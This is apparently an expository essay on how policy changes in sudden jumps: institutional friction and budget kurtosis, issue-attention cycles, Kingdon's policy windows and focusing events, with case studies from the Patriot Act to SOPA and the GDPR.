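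If the changes followed a normal distribution with the same overall spread, only about 12 of the hundred would be as small as 1%, most would be moderate, and a change of 20% or more would occur less than once in five hundred years. In the example, a forecaster who expects each year to look like the one before will be nearly right in 90 of the hundred years, but the other ten contain more than two thirds of all the movement.

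A budget can have high kurtosis even if it changes little overall. If only one of the hundred changes were 20% and the other ninety-nine were 1%, the budget would change much less, but its kurtosis would rise to about 64. Kurtosis also ignores the order of the changes. Ten large changes spread over a century give the same kurtosis as ten in a row, though the second pattern looks more like one long upheaval than a series of jumps.

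### Friction across institutions

Governments produce this pattern partly because of institutional friction, the rules and costs that keep a political system from responding to new information until pressure is high. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003), in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, begin with a government that has no friction. Its response R to a signal S is R = βS, where β is the benefit of responding, so smooth changes in the world produce smooth changes in policy. If acting has a cost C, the response becomes R = βS − C, and the government does nothing until the benefit covers the cost.

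A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose pressure for change follows a normal distribution, and the government ignores any pressure below a threshold but responds in full to anything above it. If the threshold is one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread), the kurtosis of the government's responses is about 4.5. Raising the threshold to two standard deviations increases the kurtosis to about 24, even though the distribution of pressure is the same. Real pressure can also build up from year to year, which would make the eventual response larger.

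Jones and colleagues give Social Security, the American public pension system, as an example. Between 1939 and 1950, two presidents and several official reports called for expanding it. Members of Congress introduced 54 bills on it in 1941 alone, but Congress made only two very minor changes. Then in August 1950 President Truman signed a law that raised old-age and survivors' benefits by 77% and covered far more people. A political system with less friction might have reached the same point through ten modest reforms.

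To test the idea more widely, Jones and colleagues compared 15 sets of American data. They sorted hearings, laws, executive orders and news stories into about twenty topics and calculated how much each topic's share of the total changed from year to year. They also ranked the institutions by how hard it is to act in them. A stock trade needs only a buyer and a seller, for example, while a law needs both houses of Congress and the president. They ranked budgets hardest, because large budget changes face the same obstacles as laws and must also overcome office routine. If friction causes jumps, kurtosis should be higher where it is harder to act.

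| What they measured | Expected friction | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Stock market, daily returns | Lowest | 7.6 |
| Elections: House, Senate, president | Low | 3.7, 4.5, 5.9 |
| *New York Times* stories on politics | Low | 10.2 |
| Hearings: House, Senate | Moderate | 29.3, 28.4 |
| Stories in *Congressional Quarterly*, a specialist magazine | Moderate | 23.5 |
| Executive orders | High | 9.8 |
| Laws | High | 23.8 |
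| Federal spending, 1800 to 1994 | Highest | 59.6 |
| Spending authority granted by Congress, 1947 to 2000 | Highest | 85.3 |

Every kurtosis figure is above 3, and the broad groups fall in the expected order. The average is about 6 for markets, elections and news, about 23 for hearings, executive orders, laws and specialist coverage, and 72 for budgets. But hearings were expected to be smoother than laws and were jumpier. Executive orders had about the same kurtosis as newspaper stories, perhaps because a president who can act alone has less need to save up changes.

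Kurtosis is a crude measure because a few extreme values can dominate it, so Jones and colleagues had to drop all changes above 1,000% before calculating it. They also measured how quickly increases become rarer as they get larger. By this measure, news, hearings, specialist coverage, executive orders and laws ranked in exactly the predicted order, with laws the most prone to large jumps. Increases were also more abrupt than cuts. Governments tended to take up new subjects quickly but withdraw from old ones more gradually, perhaps because those who benefit from a programme defend it.

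The figures for laws count how many Congress passed on a topic, so a law that remakes the pension system counts the same as one that corrects a date in the pension rules. These counts measure legislative activity more than how much policy changed. The budget figures are better evidence about policy because they record how much money the government committed.

Similar patterns appear outside the United States. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009), by Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, compared budgets across several levels of government and different kinds of political system. *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory*, a 2018 review by Beyer, Breunig and Radojevic, reports that the study found severe jumps in all of them, and that the size of the jumps varied with how hard each country's institutions made it to act. The "law" in the title is a power law, a distribution in which doubling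 the size of a change always makes it rarer by the same factor, so that very large changes remain possible. Researchers often identify a power law by plotting the data on logarithmic scales and looking for a straight line. According to PoliSciData's *Why Log-Log Plots Mislead*, Jones and two co-authors warned in 2020 that such plots can mislead. Budget changes may not follow a power law exactly, but their distribution could still be far from normal.

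The amount of friction varies between institutions. Baumgartner and colleagues cite a study finding that more bureaucratic Texas school districts adjusted their spending more smoothly, presumably because they were better at gathering information. Another study they cite found smaller budget jumps in American states with stronger governors. So a government can reduce the jumps, though probably not eliminate them, by noticing problems earlier or making decisions easier.

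### Objections and replies

A heavy-tailed distribution has more very large changes than a bell curve allows, but, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge, it does not prove that friction caused them. Bandwagons, in which politicians or investors copy each other and a small movement grows into a large one, produce the same shape. The shocks that governments respond to may also be uneven. The biggest rises in American federal spending since 1800 came with major wars, and even a government that responded perfectly would have spent much more in 1942 than in 1940.

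Pooling different subjects can also create the pattern. Suppose changes in each of ten topics are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1% for nine topics and 10% for the tenth. No topic has unusual jumps on its own, but the pooled changes have a kurtosis of about 25. Jones and colleagues accept that pooling may have mixed different processes in this way. They repeated the budget analysis with broader categories and found no difference, but describe these checks as rudimentary.

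The best reply to all these doubts comes from comparing institutions that deal with the same issues, as Baumgartner, Mortensen and colleagues (2009) did within the United States, Belgium and Denmark. Each institution they studied covered the full range of public issues, so uneven shocks from outside should have affected them all. They still found more friction at later stages of policymaking in every country. This does not rule out bandwagons, which could be stronger at some stages than at others, but a mixture of quiet and volatile topics could hardly explain this pattern by itself. Friction is probably a large part of the explanation, though nobody has measured how large.

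A more practical complaint is that the theory cannot predict when a jump will come or which way it will go. Baumgartner and colleagues concede that "we cannot foresee the timing or the outcomes of the punctuations", and expect good predictions only for the system as a whole. Beyer and colleagues find the research still somewhat vague about what makes attention shift. A writer can therefore call any quiet period an equilibrium and any reform a punctuation once it has happened.

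The theory is still open to refutation, since normally distributed budget changes would have counted heavily against it. Seismologists similarly cannot say when a particular fault will slip, but they know roughly how much rarer large earthquakes are than small ones, and engineers can design buildings with that in mind. A policy writer can likewise expect long waits and rare large openings, but the theory doesn't predict when an opening will come or whether it will favour her side. The wave of enthusiasm for nuclear power, for example, was an opening for the industry, which was ready for it.

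Research on thermostatic models raises a different doubt, because it finds that governments respond to the public fairly smoothly. In Christopher Wlezien's version (1995), people have a preferred level of spending on, say, defence, and react to the gap between that level and the actual one. When spending rises, the gap shrinks and fewer people ask for more. Politicians also respond to the gap, so policy moves towards what the public wants in steps roughly proportionate to the gap. Wlezien found the public reacting this way to American spending on defence, and on several social programmes taken together. Policy jumps only if something outside the model jumps first, such as public opinion during a war.

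These findings conflict less than they seem to. Thermostatic studies estimate the average policy response to public opinion over many years, while kurtosis describes how uneven the changes are. A government could give the public roughly what it wants over twenty years but make most of the changes in three of those years. Wlezien evidently saw no contradiction, since he co-wrote the 2009 study of budget jumps.

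The thermostatic account should work best where people know roughly what the government is doing and can say whether they want more or less of it. That is plausible for defence spending but less so for reactor licensing in 1960, when most people had no idea what the rules were. Friction also affects how closely government follows public opinion. In the second of the 2006 essays, Baumgartner's co-authors compared what Americans called the country's most important problem with what their institutions then did. They expected the match to be closest where acting was easiest, and found that differences in friction accounted for most of the pattern. So hearings may follow public concern quite closely even when laws do not.

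### Attention, attitudes and newcomers

None of these data sets records what legislators or officials believed, so the jumps in them are not direct evidence that anyone's attitudes changed. Jones argued in 1994 that sudden reversals rarely come from changes in basic preferences. He thought they happen because people attend to one side of a question at a time and then shift their attention to another.

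A senator might want both cheap electricity and safe towns. She supports new reactors while the debate is about prices and opposes them when it turns to accidents. Her attitude to reactors has reversed, but she cares about low prices and safety as much as before. If Jones is right, attitudes to particular policies can change within months, without the years of persuasion that campaigners expect to need. By the same reasoning, they can change back just as fast when the debate shifts back.

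Policy can also jump without anyone changing their mind. When an issue moves beyond the specialists, many more people gain a say in it, and Baumgartner and colleagues observe that the newcomers usually favour change. The old members of a committee may keep their views but lose control of the decision. From outside, this looks as though the political class has changed its mind.

Attitudes may change long before policy does. Roosevelt and Truman had both wanted to expand Social Security for years before the 1950 law did so. A researcher who looked only at statutes would date the change in attitudes to 1950, even though powerful people already held that view and friction had delayed the law. A stalled policy is therefore weak evidence that elites oppose changing it.

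Other theorists focus on beliefs. The political scientist Paul Sabatier and his colleagues describe policy as a contest between coalitions, each held together by shared beliefs. In their account, coalitions can adjust some of those beliefs as they argue with their opponents over time, and this learning can lead to major reform through compromise, without a sudden rush of attention. Both theories allow for a long calm followed by a large new law, but they differ over what legislators were thinking during the calm.

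## Focusing events and policy windows: what research finds

Punctuated equilibrium theory does not explain what sets off a particular jump. Beyer and colleagues note that its researchers mostly borrow their answer from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who argued that shocks open short windows for reform. The economist Anthony Downs and the political scientist Thomas Birkland developed two other influential accounts. All three based their theories on close study of a few issues. Later studies with much larger samples tested whether shocks change policy and found average effects far weaker than the Sputnik and thalidomide cases suggest.

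### Downs and the issue-attention cycle

Downs published "Up and Down with Ecology" in 1972, soon after pollution had become a national concern in the United States. He thought public interest in many domestic problems went through a five-stage cycle and faded long before anyone solved them, and he expected the same to happen with pollution.

In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and worries some specialists, but the public has hardly noticed it. In the second stage, alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm, a striking event frightens people, who also feel confident that the country can fix the problem if it tries. Simonpoli (2023) gives the photograph of a drowned child washed up on the Turkish shore as a recent trigger. In the third stage, people realise that a solution may need a great deal of money or take something away from those who benefit from the present arrangement,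 as when reducing smog requires people to drive less. Interest gradually declines in the fourth stage, as some people get discouraged, others get bored, and a newer problem reaches its own second stage. In the fifth, the post-problem stage, the issue gets only occasional bursts of attention, though the agencies and programmes created earlier may still be working on it.

Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle. It applies best to those that harm only a minority, come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are not exciting enough to hold the public's attention for long.

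He based all this on observation rather than measurement, and he did not settle whether the public discovers the costs before or after the government acts. The order matters to anyone waiting with a proposal. If people discover the costs first, their enthusiasm may leave nothing behind, but if they discover them afterwards, the government will already have created organisations that remain when interest falls. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, pointed out this gap and looked for the cycle in the structure of the US government. They collected 2,071 cases between March 1933 and July 1982 in which a federal organisation was created, replaced or abolished, and sorted them by subject.

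Almost every subject had a clear peak decade. Changes were most concentrated for the environment, with 67% in the 1970s, and least concentrated for natural resources, with 29% in its peak decade. Changes were most frequent when public concern was at its highest or just afterwards, so the government usually acted before interest faded.

Peters and Hogwood also reported that activity was on average 66% higher after a peak than before it. This finding is weaker than it looks, because their "1930s" cover less than seven years and their "1970s" run to mid-1982. When their counts are converted to yearly averages, the results are more mixed for the five subjects that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s.

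| Subject | Peak decade | Changes per year before the peak | Changes per year after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 1940s | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| International affairs | 1940s | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Housing | 1940s | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Welfare | 1960s | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Transportation | 1960s | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Activity stayed above its earlier level in three subjects but not in two others. Much of the later activity reworked what the first rush had produced. In commerce, where the New Deal had created many new bodies, replacements made up 38% of changes in the 1930s and 76% in the 1940s. Someone whose idea was left out of the first rush may therefore get a second chance when officials repair its results.

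### Kingdon's three streams

While Downs described the public, Kingdon studied how a subject gets onto the government's agenda, and why officials then consider some solutions and ignore others. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he carried out more than 240 interviews with people involved in federal policymaking, mainly on health and transportation. Mucciaroni writes in *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process* that Kingdon adapted a model organisation theorists had developed to describe decisions in universities. In that model, problems, solutions and decision-makers arrive separately, and timing largely determines which ones end up together.

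Kingdon divided policymaking into three mostly independent streams. The problem stream contains the conditions that officials think they should do something about, which they learn of from statistics, complaints about existing programmes, and focusing events. In the policy stream, specialists such as researchers, congressional staff and civil servants work out proposals and criticise each other's. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of personnel, pressure from interest groups and the national mood. A policy window opens when a change in the problem or politics stream makes officials receptive. An advocate, whom Kingdon calls a policy entrepreneur, can then attach an existing proposal to a current problem.

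Advocates can often use the same event to support different proposals. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe Kingdon's framework as a theory for situations where there is more than one way to think about a problem. A school shooting can be described as a problem of guns, mental illness or unlocked doors, and each description favours people who have been working on a different solution. Similarly, in 1957 Stewart McClure presented Sputnik, a Soviet rocket success, as a failure of American schools.

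Specialists propose many ideas, and most are dropped before a policy window opens. Kingdon found that the ideas that last tend to be technically feasible, meaning that somebody has worked out how officials would carry them out, and to fit the values of specialists in the field. They also look likely to withstand later objections because the cost is tolerable, the public would probably go along, and enough elected politicians would be receptive. The advice has hardly changed since. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, still describes three streams and brief windows, and finds that the strongest proposals are viable and easy to implement.

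An idea rarely meets these criteria when it first appears. Its advocates spend years on papers, speeches, hearings and bills with no chance of passing, a process Kingdon calls "softening up". His account is therefore partly gradualist. The agenda can change within weeks, but specialists take years to judge which ideas are sensible, and that judgement determines which proposals they can offer once politicians are listening.

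Policy windows can open without a disaster. In May 1999 the Bundestag, the German parliament, replaced a citizenship law that had been in force for nearly 87 years, as Beyer and colleagues recount. The window opened in the politics stream, when a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens won the September 1998 election. It narrowed in February 1999, when the coalition lost a state election in Hesse and, with it, its majority in the upper house. The opposition had campaigned there against dual citizenship. The coalition then dropped its plan to allow dual citizenship generally and passed the rest. Other windows open on a known date, for example when a law expires and Congress has to renew it.

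Kingdon listed several reasons a policy window closes. Officials may feel that they have dealt with the problem, or they may have tried, failed and become unwilling to put in more effort. The event may drop out of the news, a sympathetic minister may leave, or nobody may have a usable proposal. Kingdon was also more cautious about focusing events than many people who cite him. He thought they seldom put a subject on the agenda by themselves, and mostly matter when they confirm an existing worry or come as one of several similar events.

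The framework is persuasive as a description but hard to test. Mucciaroni reports the criticism that no outcome could falsify it, because a researcher can say that the streams joined if a bill passes and that they didn't if it fails. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) ask whether the flexibility that lets scholars apply the framework almost anywhere also makes its concepts hard to measure. They do draw the clear implication that attention can shift dramatically without policy changing until people are both willing and able to act. Kingdon's evidence is also better on the agenda than on legislation, because he mostly asked his interviewees what they were paying attention to.

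### Birkland's four kinds of disaster

Birkland defined focusing events in a way that let researchers count them. Such an event is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible, and affects a particular place or group of people. Policymakers and the public learn of it at practically the same time, which leaves officials and industry no time to prepare an explanation. Thalidomide barely qualifies in 1962, because the FDA and Senator Kefauver knew the story before the public did. Slow harms such as soil erosion do not qualify, however large they become.

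Birkland calls such an event a potential focusing event until it has focused anyone's attention. His *After Disaster* (1997) and an article the following year compare what happened in Congress after hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on the book, his model holds that the attention an event gets depends on press coverage, deaths and damage, how widely the harm extends, how many groups mobilise to discuss it, and the tone of what they say about existing policy.

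The model fits earthquakes better than hurricanes, although hurricanes strike the United States far more often. According to the slides, this is because earthquakes involve more politics. Seismologists and engineers formed an organised community that wanted the government to reduce earthquake damage in advance, through research and stronger buildings, and in 1977 Congress gave them a federal programme to defend. Hurricanes had no comparable group. People in the affected states wanted help with rebuilding, and once they had it, no particular group went on to question why so many houses were built on the beach.

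Congressional testimony reflects the difference. Witnesses at hurricane hearings talked mostly about disaster relief, whether or not the hearing concerned a specific storm. Witnesses at earthquake hearings also talked mostly about relief when the hearing concerned a specific earthquake, but otherwise they talked mainly about the federal programme for reducing earthquake damage. So even with organised advocates, attention went to relief after a disaster. The advocates' advantage was that they kept prevention under discussion between disasters.

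Oil spills are the clearest case of a focusing event leading to legislation. For about fourteen years, Congress had failed to agree on a law about liability for spills, partly because the House and Senate disagreed over whether it should preempt stricter state laws. The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and seventeen months later President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The act left states free to impose stricter liability and required double hulls on new tankers. Environmental groups were already organised, the pictures were easy to understand, and the oil industry could hardly defend the spill.

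Nuclear power had organised supporters and opponents. After the accident at Three Mile Island, opponents could point to the melted core, while supporters could reply that the containment building had held and nobody had died. The accident attracted enormous attention but did little to bring the two sides together.

Organised advocates matter because someone has to argue that a policy caused the damage, propose an alternative, and keep attending hearings after media coverage ends. Otherwise, legislators hear mainly from victims who need money. Birkland and Schwaeble (2019), in *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, argue that an event leads to policy change through a complex process, which involves attention to the problems it revealed and evidence that people have learned from it.

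Birkland's comparison covers only one country and four subjects, and its evidence on nuclear accidents comes almost entirely from one case. The subjects differ in many ways besides how well their advocates are organised. For instance, earthquakes are rarer than hurricanes, and oil spills have an obvious culprit. His explanation is plausible, but four subjects are too few to separate the effect of advocates from these other differences.

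### Natural disasters in 85 countries

If shocks generally push governments to reform, countries that suffer more of them should reform more. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, tested this for 85 countries. Under an agreement that ran from 2005 to 2015, governments rated their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 tasks for reducing disaster risk, such as early warning and preparedness. The researchers checked whether the change in each country's average rating between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 was related to the disasters it had in 2007–2011, measured by number of events, deaths, people affected and economic losses. They divided each measure by the country's own long-term average, so that unusually bad years would stand out even in countries where disasters are common.

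There was no positive relationship between disasters and reported progress. Countries with more frequent or more severe disasters than usual tended to report slightly less progress than the others, but the correlations were very weak. The result held for rich and poor countries, for different kinds of disaster, and for baselines of 10, 20, 30 and 40 years.

Countries varied widely. In the years studied, Chile and Japan both suffered economic losses several times their thirty-year average. Chile then reported an improvement of 0.85 points, the second largest of all, while Japan reported none, despite the 2011 earthquake and tsunami that wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant.

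Japan's zero also shows that the ratings can miss major reforms. The government replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012, but that hardly registers on a scale for general disaster planning. The scale also excludes international measures, such as the tsunami warning system that countries around the Indian Ocean built after the 2004 disaster, which Nohrstedt and colleagues mention. The ratings are self-reported, and an official who has just lived through a catastrophe may rate the country's preparations more harshly.

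The study's timing can also hide sudden change. If a government reformed within a year of a disaster in 2008, the reform would raise its rating for the first period, which is the starting point, and make its later improvement look smaller. The study is therefore better evidence against a delayed effect than against an immediate one. It also averages over many modest events, because a flood that affects 100 people is enough to enter the disaster database.

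Some of the same researchers studied local governments in *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (2022). Disasters again had limited effects overall, but in countries with more capacity to adapt, cities that had suffered larger economic losses took more measures against the type of disaster that had just struck.

### Mass shootings and gun laws

American gun policy allows a sharper test, because the fifty states make their own laws and nobody can predict where the next mass shooting will happen. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020), Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin compared states that had just had a mass shooting with states that had not. They used about 25 years of state legislation, including more than 20,000 gun bills, of which more than 3,000 became law.

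In the year after a mass shooting, legislators in the state where it happened introduced 15% more gun bills. The increase was larger when the shooting got more press coverage. *Gun control fails quickly in Congress after each mass shooting*, an article in The Conversation, reports that mass shootings influence lawmakers more than other homicides do, although they account for less than 1% of American gun deaths. Attention therefore depends on how dramatic an event is, and not only on the number of victims.

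Enacted laws followed a different pattern. The number of laws that *loosened* gun restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a shooting in states where Republicans controlled the legislature. The researchers found no significant change in enacted laws where Democrats controlled it. Some Democratic states did tighten their laws, as California did after the San Bernardino shooting of 2015, but not often enough to produce a significant change on average.

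Each party could regard its response as a solution, because restricting guns makes sense if the problem is that they are too easy to get, and letting more people carry them makes sense if the problem is that the victims were unarmed. This is quantitative evidence for Kingdon's point about ambiguity, and it means that the shock an advocate is waiting for may help her opponents instead.

The extra bills were also too few to produce many laws. The figures imply an average of about 16 gun bills per state per year, so a 15% increase adds two or three. Roughly one bill in seven usually becomes law, which means about one additional law for every three shootings. An effect of that size is hard to detect in laws that tighten restrictions, so the failure to detect one in Democratic states may be partly due to a lack of data.

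A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) seems to contradict the study. It found that state gun-control laws jumped in the one or two years after high-profile mass shootings since the 1999 Columbine school massacre, with states passing hundreds of measures in those periods. Both findings can be right, because when a massacre alarms the whole country, legislators respond even in states where no shooting happened, and comparing states in the same year cancels out any response they share. The Post's method captures this national reaction, but it concentrates on the most prominent shootings and cannot show how many of the laws would have passed anyway.

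Party control does not always decide the outcome either. In 2018 Florida's Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21 within a month of the Parkland school shooting. The Inquirer reported that Congress had passed no new restrictions after mass shootings in recent years. Ten days later, and a month after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, President Biden signed a federal gun law that had some Republican support. Poliquin suggested to UCLA Anderson Review that the pattern might change because supporters of gun control had become better organised and would now have well-informed people ready to promote specific policies each time the issue made news.

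### Why the famous cases and the averages disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how people choose cases. Suppose five out of a hundred alarming events lead to major laws, and historians write about those five and two of the failures. A reader of the histories would conclude that such events lead to laws about 70% of the time, when the true figure is 5%.

Case studies also lack a comparison with countries that had no disaster. About three quarters of the countries that Nohrstedt and colleagues studied reported better policy in the second period, including many with few disasters. A researcher who picked a flooded country and looked for later reforms would therefore have found them about three times out of four, and could easily have attributed them to the flood.

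Averages mislead in the other direction, by understating the effects of shocks. They combine great catastrophes with events that few people outside the district remember, and shocks that push policy in opposite directions can cancel out. If every shooting led half the states to tighten their gun laws and the other half to loosen them by the same amount, the average change would be zero even if each state's laws changed substantially. A null average is strong evidence that shocks do not reliably produce a particular reform, but weaker evidence that they have no effect.

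The rest of the gap lies between getting an issue onto the agenda and passing a law. The evidence that shocks increase attention is fairly consistent, and includes the increase in gun bills and the hearings that followed disasters. Passing a law involves more institutional friction, so many shocks never lead to one.

Some features recur among measures that passed after a shock. A group was already working on the subject and had a proposal, the proposal seemed to address what had just happened, and its opponents were disorganised or could not risk being seen to resist. Whoever controlled the legislature also wanted the change or feared the consequences of refusing it. The gun study supports this last condition with a large sample. Evidence for the others comes mainly from case studies like Birkland's, and researchers may notice these features more readily when they study successes than when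 they study failures. Many bills that failed after a shock, including most gun bills, also had drafts and advocates.

### What base rate a planner can use

No study gives a general probability that a shock will lead to a binding law, and any such figure would depend on what counted as a shock. Very few of the floods in a disaster database change national law. The rate would be much higher among events that most adults can name, partly because leading to a law helps make an event famous.

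The gun study provides the closest thing to a usable estimate of how a shock affects attention. It found about 15% more bills introduced in the affected state over the following year. To estimate the chance of enactment, a cautious planner should start with the usual success rate of similar proposals, about one in seven in the gun data, and assume that a typical shock does not raise it. A nationally prominent event, an organised group with a draft proposal, and a sympathetic majority would each justify a higher estimate, though the research does not show how much higher. If the majority is hostile, the planner should expect the shock to help the other side.

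Even this number may not apply well to new technologies. Gun control and flood protection are old subjects on which most legislators already have a position, and shootings and floods recur every year. Politicians may be less committed to a position on a frightening new technology, which would make large changes easier, but there may also be fewer organised advocates and fewer workable draft laws. Measuring how often scares about such technologies lead to laws would require listing the scares as they happen, before their outcomes are known, and following every one for several years.

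## Shocks of the internet age, 2001 to 2021

Averages over hundreds of disasters don't show what proposals officials had already drafted when each disaster struck, or who could block those officials. Five more recent cases have fuller records of both. Like Sputnik, they are famous, but their outcomes vary more. In one, a sudden rush of attention stopped a bill that had looked likely to pass. In another, scandals led to years of hearings in Washington, but the only broad privacy law that followed quickly was in California.

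### The USA PATRIOT Act, 2001

President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. The act made it easier for the FBI and other agencies to tap communications, search property, obtain records and trace money. The Justice Department had given Congress a first draft little more than a week after the attacks.

The department could work that fast partly because many of the ideas were old. Global Issues' *The USA PATRIOT Act Was Planned Before 9/11* summarises the work of James Dempsey and David Cole, two civil liberties lawyers who traced some of the act's most disputed provisions to the Reagan administration. Congress rejected those proposals on constitutional grounds, as it later did similar ones from the first President Bush. In August 1996 the House removed wiretapping provisions from an antiterrorism bill after civil liberties groups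 protested, according to EPIC, a privacy group. Critics of the act had a reason to stress its origins, but readers can check the record of rejected bills.

The Senate passed the Patriot Act by 98 votes to 1 and the House by 357 to 66. Congress had refused similar powers five years earlier, when many of the same members were serving. Even so, the votes are weak evidence that those members had changed their minds, because a member who has barely seen a bill is mostly deciding whether to be seen opposing it. Negotiators settled the final text informally, and one senator complained in the Congressional Record (2001) that the two houses had not held the formal conference he had been promised. In History News Network's *The Patriot Act Wasn't Given Real Scrutiny* (2005), a law professor wrote that most House Democrats got a copy of the bill only shortly before the vote.

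Congress hedged by setting many of the surveillance sections to expire at the end of 2005. But the Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Act* describes how both houses approved bills in July 2005 to make most of them permanent. Bush signed the resulting law in March 2006. A section covering business records stayed temporary and lapsed in 2020. In *Secrecy and negligence*, Bendix and Quirk (2015) saw little prospect of lasting limits on surveillance unless Congress changed how it was organised.

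The Justice Department also drafted a sequel to the Patriot Act. By July 2003 the sequel was losing support, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Planned Sequel to Patriot Act Losing Audience*, and Viet Dinh, the official who had done most to shape the original, had left the department. Although the president was sympathetic and Republicans controlled Congress, the chance to pass the sequel was gone within two years of the attacks.

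### Fukushima and German nuclear power, 2011

In 2000 a German government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the electricity companies to phase out nuclear power. A 2002 law banned new plants and gave each existing one a fixed amount of electricity to generate before it closed, which amounted to an average life of 32 years per plant (IAEA, 2013). In December 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition loosened the limits, giving plants built before 1980 eight more years and newer ones up to fourteen. Merkel called nuclear power "a bridge technology" that would be needed until renewable energy could replace it, according to Electricity Forum's *Germany extends reprieve to nuclear plants*.

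On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Three days later German Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended the extension of her country's reactor lifetimes for three months, saying Germany could not "go on as if nothing had happened" (Global Issues, *Japan Atomic Woes Trigger Policy Review in Germany*, 2011). An ethics commission advised that the country could give up nuclear power within a decade. On 30 May, according to Digges (2011), Merkel announced an exit by 2022 and called it a "fundamental" rethink. The Bundestag approved the exit by a large majority on 30 June, and the law took effect on 6 August, less than five months after the accident.

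Her officials had an earlier phase-out to build on. According to the German nuclear regulator BASE, the new law cancelled the 2010 extension and restored the electricity allowances of 2002. Its main addition was a fixed closing date for every reactor. Companies, regulators and courts had worked with the older rules for eight years, so few questions remained about how a phase-out would work.

Merkel reversed her public position within days, but her private view is harder to establish. Fukushima had shown that a rich country with skilled engineers could lose control of a reactor, which is a good reason to reconsider. But her party also faced an election on 27 March in Baden-Württemberg, a state it had governed for almost 58 years, and it lost power there despite the moratorium. The timing is consistent with both conviction and fear of losing votes. The Social Democrats and Greens had long wanted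 a phase-out, so there was a large majority for one as soon as the governing parties changed position. France and Britain, which had no comparable phase-out ready to adopt, kept nuclear power after the accident.

The reversal lasted, and Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023. It had kept them running three and a half months past the deadline because Russia had cut gas supplies, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Germany*. By contrast, the 2010 extension, which came out of ordinary politics, had lasted about three months.

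### SOPA and PIPA, 2012

The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate would have let courts order American companies to cut off foreign websites accused of piracy. Film and music companies supported the bills, which had co-sponsors from both parties. On 18 January 2012, Wikipedia and thousands of other sites shut down for a day or displayed protests, and urged visitors to contact Congress.

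The news organisation ProPublica was already tracking members' positions, so this case, unlike the others, has counts from just before and just after the shock. ProPublica's *SOPA Opera Update* gives combined figures for both houses.

| Position | Start of 18 January | Early 19 January |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 80 | 65 |
| Oppose | 31 | 101 |
| Leaning no | 0 | 41 |
| Unknown or undecided | 429 | 332 |

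The number of members opposed or leaning that way rose by 111 in a day, but few of the new opponents had switched from support. The "unknown" group shrank by 97 and the supporters by only 15, so nearly nine in ten of the new opponents probably had no recorded position before. Even 15 may overstate the reversals, because ProPublica had counted some members as supporters based on their votes on related bills, and "leaning no" was a new category that day. The firmest evidence of reversals is that at least six co-sponsors withdrew, while nobody announced support.

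The programmer who built the tracker explained in *SOPA Opera* (dansnguyen) that politicians don't need to take a hard position on a minor issue before a vote. Most members had therefore given the bills little thought or kept their views to themselves. The protest forced them to speak when nearly all the pressure came from one side. Some opposed the bills only "as currently written", which left them room to support a revised version.

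By the evening of 19 January, opponents in the House outnumbered supporters 100 to 26, but PIPA still had 37 supporters and only 22 opponents in the Senate, according to Neowin's *SOPA opposition in Congress grows to 122 members*. Congressional leaders postponed both bills indefinitely the next day. Stopping a bill takes far fewer people than passing one. PIPA's supporters needed 60 votes to get past determined opponents, and few leaders will spend time on a bill that has become an embarrassment.

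SOPA and PIPA were already drafted when the burst of attention came, and it led to their defeat. Their opponents had an alternative bill, the OPEN Act, which did not pass either. Most of them wanted to stop SOPA and PIPA, and once they had, there was little pressure to pass a replacement. The defeat held for more than a decade. In 2025 Representative Zoe Lofgren, who had fought SOPA, introduced a narrower bill to block foreign piracy sites.

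### Snowden and the GDPR, 2013 to 2016

The European Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in January 2012 to replace a 1995 directive. Companies would need people's explicit consent to collect their data, and could face fines of up to 2% of worldwide income. *Regulating the European data-driven economy* (Laurer and Seidl, 2020) traces this draft to institutions that earlier data protection law had created and that strengthened the position of privacy advocates inside the Commission.

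The European Parliament was about to weaken the proposed data protection regulation. *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation* (Rossi, 2018) describes a lobbying campaign that European officials called unprecedented. By May 2013 members had proposed more than 3,000 amendments, and the lead committee had postponed its vote. Jan Albrecht, the Green member in charge of the text, said that over 80% of the amendments suggested by outsiders came from companies, and he feared that Parliament would weaken existing law. On 6 June the responsible commissioner promised only that protection would not fall below the 1995 level.

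The next day European readers learned from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), that the agency was collecting data from Google, Facebook and other American companies. Rossi counted articles in leading newspapers of the five largest EU countries and found that coverage of internet privacy tripled. The companies had been lobbying alongside the US government and now had to distance themselves from it. Conservative members of Parliament who had been sympathetic to business called for a clause against NSA surveillance. Albrecht said everyone was surprised that the political groups took only two hours to agree on amendments that made the text stricter.

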